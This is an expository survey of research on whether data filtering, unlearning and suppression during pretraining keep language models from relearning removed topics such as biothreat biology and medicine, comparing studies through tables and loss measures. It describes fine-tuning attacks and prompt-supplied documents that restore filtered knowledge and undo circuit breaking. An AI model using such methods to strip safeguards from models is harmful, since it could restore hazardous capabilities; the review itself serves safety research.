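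In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) filtered the Spanish stories out of a set of English and Spanish children's stories, then trained a model with 64 million weights on the rest. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model became much better at predicting Spanish text. A filtered model can therefore be easier to reteach than one that never trained on the topic. It can also be harder to reteach if the filter removed related material that would have helped. Either way, the retained text may help an attacker through near-copies of the filtered text, facts that imply the missing ones, or general skills.

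Filtering also leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the difference, and Shilov and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on what was left. Both count as retraining by the same procedure if that procedure is to train for a fixed length of time. O'Brien and colleagues departed from it slightly with their weaker filter, because in the last stage of training they replaced the removed documents with scientific documents that a second classifier had approved. Keeping the training length fixed also means that a filtered model trains more on everything else. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia, the gain on general topics was equivalent to using 10% to 15% more training compute.

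### Ten thousand steps on the removed topic

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. The last 50 billion tokens were a separate stage with more instructional and specialist text. The strong filter removed 9.4% of the documents in that stage. The weaker filter had a second classifier check suspicious documents before rejecting any, and removed 5.0%.

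The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Training data | Options shown together | Answers rated separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
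|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The attack consisted of two passes through about 24,000 scientific papers on the removed topic, or 305 million tokens. These included papers that WMDP's creators had used to write its questions, so the attacker had unusually relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice training only small add-on matrices. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps.

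Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long. The researchers tried circuit breaking both alone and with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. Circuit breaking had also failed on the airplane images.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic. Circuit breaking quickly failed, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* had described this stability as the ideal behavior of a retrained model. Circuit breaking had left knowledge in the weights that training on harmless text could restore, while filtering had mostly kept the models from learning it.

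O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material.

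The experiment also left little knowledge to recover, because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance when the models rated answers separately. The researchers had trained their models only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the original benchmark, and other open models of similar size were more capable. They based their claim of resistance on curves of accuracy during the attack and set no fixed accuracy that would count as a breach. An official with a threshold $\tau$ would have to compare the curves with it herself, and the result would hold only for the attacks the researchers ran.

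### Supplying the information in the prompt

An attacker who has the missing information can also put it in the prompt without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of papers about the removed topic. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, even though they had not learned these facts in pretraining.

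Exact unlearning has the same limitation. If the retrained model can use a paper on viruses pasted into its prompt, the unlearned model can too, because the exact unlearning guarantee is preserved under post-processing. Shilov and colleagues also expect their own method to have this weakness, though they didn't test it.

Circuit breaking helped when the attacker supplied only the abstract, and models that combined it with filtering often failed to answer. But when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract, none of the defenses worked, including the combined ones.

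O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the attacker can find a technical paper but can't follow it, because language models are good at explaining difficult texts. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same property by releasing a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material.

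### A filtered model that catches up in three steps

Glarou and Jaggi's results were much less favorable to filtering. They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per weight. They filtered out medicine, a harmless topic on which small models can show measurable knowledge, and tried to keep biology, the most closely related topic. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on research papers from PubMed, a biomedical archive.

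They measured recovery by how well a model predicts papers it hasn't trained on. For a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(w)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_w(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss means better predictions. The attack succeeds when the model's loss on PubMed falls to that of a model pretrained on the unfiltered data.

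The largest filtered model reached that point after 0.10 million tokens, or two or three steps of about 41,000 tokens each. That is roughly 16 papers, if they were about as long as those in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Smaller models needed about as much text, up to 0.13 million tokens.

Before the attack, the filtered model was already close to the unfiltered model on PubMed. Its loss was only 0.21 higher, so it typically gave the correct next token about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it ($e^{-0.21} \approx 0.81$). Glarou and Jaggi also tuned the attack, searching over learning rates for every model and reporting the one that reached the target soonest.

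### Filtering tokens and localizing knowledge

Rathi and Radford tried to remove the medical text that a document filter leaves behind. They labeled individual tokens and replaced the medical ones with a placeholder, so the model neither read them nor learned to predict them. In a milder version, the model still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. The largest models had 1.8 billion weights.

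They measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown in compute. They fitted a curve of loss on medical text against training compute for unfiltered models, and found the compute $C_b$ at which the curve reached the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is $C_f/C_b$, where $C_f$ is the compute used to train the filtered model. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams.

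These figures describe the models before any attack, and the difference afterward was much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on PubMed until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as models unlearned with RMU, while models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Token removal therefore raised the number of tokens needed about 9 times as much as document filtering did, although its slowdown before the attack was over 200 times as large. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining.

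Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison and found a smaller advantage. At 1.03 billion weights, their version of token removal needed 2.2 times as many PubMed tokens as document filtering. Their document filter was more aggressive, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, the token-filtered model is still a retrained model, but its forget set consists of passages instead of whole documents. A developer can therefore make the retrained model more resistant by choosing the forget set more precisely, and an exact or certified method that used the same forget set would also benefit.

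Shilov and colleagues instead let the model train on the unwanted topic but confined what it learned to weights they could delete. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Text labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, they set the reserved weights to zero while the model made its predictions, so that it learned to work without them. The rest of the text trained all the weights as usual. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

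Localized training works well even when some documents are mislabeled. In the story experiment, one model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that nobody had labeled as Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. The unlabeled stories had mostly changed the reserved weights, which already specialized in Spanish.

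The method isn't exact unlearning, however. Most of the retained text passes through the reserved weights during training, and the biology text has shaped those weights. The biology text can therefore influence the other weights indirectly, and deleting the reserved weights doesn't undo that influence.

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared localized training with two data filters on English Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The attacker fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The last two columns show each model's loss of retained knowledge, measured as the share of training compute that could be cut from an unfiltered model with it still matching that model on the retained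 knowledge.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Compute cost on related subjects | Compute cost on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | not reported | not reported |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 7% | none (10% gain) |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% | none (15% gain) |
| Localized training | 92 million | 38% | 5% |

The filters were very durable here. The biology articles in the original dataset came to about 137 million tokens, and the attacker needed more than 60% of that amount to undo the filtering. Localized training was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Because it had also made the model slightly worse in general, the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general loss. In that comparison, the model with localized training relearned biology about as fast as the one with the weak filter.

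### Why filtering looks durable in some studies but not others

The results for document filtering differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

| Study | Model size | Topic removed | Measure of recovery | Result for document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Accuracy on questions | Resisted 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia articles | Relearned after 85–92 million tokens |
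| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on PubMed papers | Relearned after 0.10 million tokens |

Model size doesn't explain this difference. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-weight model is nearly the same size as Shilov and colleagues' model, yet it relearned from about 1/700 as much text. Shilov and colleagues used much larger batches, which accounts for part of the difference, but their attack also took more than a hundred times as many steps. Size could still affect the result at 6.9 billion weights, since nobody has run the PubMed test at that size.

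It matters a lot whether relearning is measured by text loss or by benchmark questions, and *DETER* has the best evidence of this. Glarou and Jaggi stopped each attack when the attacked model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed, then tested it on medical questions. For models with 521 million weights, the table shows how much higher the attacked model's loss on the correct answers was than the unfiltered model's.

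| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Extra loss on medical questions before the attack | Extra loss when PubMed loss had recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |

By the PubMed standard, the attacker had completely restored the filtered model, but there is no sign that the model had recovered its missing medical knowledge. It was slightly worse on medical questions than before fine-tuning. Its loss on general questions had also risen, by 0.09, so fine-tuning on papers had probably made it a little worse at answering questions of any kind. Three steps are hardly enough for a model to learn medicine, but they are enough for it to adjust to the style and layout of research papers, which improves its predictions on all of them.

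The RMU row shows hidden knowledge returning. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a filtered model, and fine-tuning then reduced that model's extra loss on medical questions from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the level of filtering alone. Fine-tuning therefore removed RMU's suppression and left roughly the ignorance that filtering had produced.

Multiple-choice accuracy can stay near chance while a model is improving, so Glarou and Jaggi scored the probability of the correct answer. The tests that O'Brien and colleagues used could therefore have missed some improvement, making their models look more resistant than they were.

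Text loss can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shilov and colleagues used it too and found filtering durable. A more likely reason is the kind of text the unfiltered model had trained on. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same sort of biology articles that the attacker used, so the filtered model had to learn their content to match it. In *DETER*, the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, and the attacker used research papers. Fine-tuning therefore trained the filtered model on a kind of text that the unfiltered model had not trained on, and this helped the filtered model reach the target.

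No one has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same few papers and check whether the filtered one still catches up, or run *DETER*'s attack on medical web pages. If the explanation is right, the figure of 0.10 million tokens reflects a low success threshold more than how fast a model can learn medicine.

The data give less support to the idea that related knowledge makes the difference. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed three neighboring subjects, which increased the training needed to relearn biology by only 8%. Related tasks mattered far more in the task 101 example. A model with 254 million weights may be too small to acquire many skills that carry over from chemistry to biology, so a stronger model could give a different result.

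Traces of the topic in retained documents do seem to help an attacker, since models resisted relearning more after token removal than after document filtering in both studies that compared them. But the advantage was a factor of 2 to 9, far smaller than the gap between *DETER* and the Wikipedia experiment.

The effect of breadth is harder to judge, because no study has varied it while keeping the model, attack and test the same. Medicine comes up in all kinds of web text, while the topics in *Deep Ignorance* are narrow and technical, so a filter can remove them more cleanly. But biology is also broad, and it was slow to relearn in the Wikipedia experiment.

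The official fears what the model could help someone do, so how well it answers questions is a better measure for her than how well it predicts papers. That makes the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* more relevant. But the paper's questions mostly test facts, and she also has to worry about skills, which none of these experiments measured after an attack.

### Models that are harder to reteach than the retrained one

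Glarou and Jaggi's main aim was to improve on filtering. They used some of the removed documents during pretraining to train the model against medicine. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents, which made up 5% of the original text. In its simplest form, that step is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_F(w),$$

where $\mathcal L_F$ is the loss on those documents, η is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary pretraining on the filtered data continued in between and repaired much of the damage to other abilities. The extra steps added about 2% to the compute.

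For the model with 1.03 billion weights, this raised the amount of text needed to reach the unfiltered model's PubMed loss about 20-fold, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. The table shows each model's loss relative to the unfiltered model before the attack, so lower is better everywhere except on medical questions.

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens needed |
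|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Compared with filtering alone, suppression raised the loss by 0.03 on general text, 0.13 on general questions and 0.15 on biology questions. The last figure means that the model typically gave each token of the correct answer about 14% less probability. This harm is not trivial, but RMU and token filtering both harmed biology performance more and added far less resistance to relearning.

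The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as much text at 113 million weights to 4, 14 and then 20 times. It isn't clear that this trend will continue, because the largest model used a gentler suppression setting than the others, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once.

Suppression was much more effective during pretraining than after it. At 521 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent on the same documents to a filtered model that had already finished pretraining. This raised the text needed by only 6%, while suppression during pretraining raised it more than 13-fold. They don't know why. Ordinary pretraining may build later abilities around the suppression, so that a few steps of fine-tuning can't reverse it.

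A high loss before the attack does not reliably indicate resistance. In one variant with 113 million weights, the ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimizer's running record of past gradients. This model's PubMed loss was 11.0 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 when the records were separate. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack, and both versions were about 1.6 times as resistant as the filtered model.

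Suppression also outperformed filtering on medical questions, so its advantage doesn't depend on the doubtful PubMed threshold. Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens, and at the end the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one. By then the token-filtered model was doing about as badly as the suppressed one, although token filtering had looked nine times weaker by the PubMed measure. Performance on medical questions matters more to the official than the PubMed measure does.

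O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they tried to improve on filtering. They rewrote the removed papers to contain false information and trained filtered models on these versions, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to add. The models seemed to relearn slightly more slowly, but their scores on the biology questions often rose even before the attack. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to make better guesses. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to fine-tuning slightly at most.

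*DETER* therefore shows that a model can resist relearning more than the retrained model does. The filtered model is the retrained model for this forget set, and the suppressed model was much harder to reteach. If that difference held across repeated pretraining runs, the suppressed model would be too resistant to have a tight certificate of closeness to retraining.

By the PubMed measure, the suppressed model was still easy to reteach in absolute terms. The attack took about 50 steps and used 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining. If the papers were as long as those in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the attacker would need around 335 of them instead of 16.
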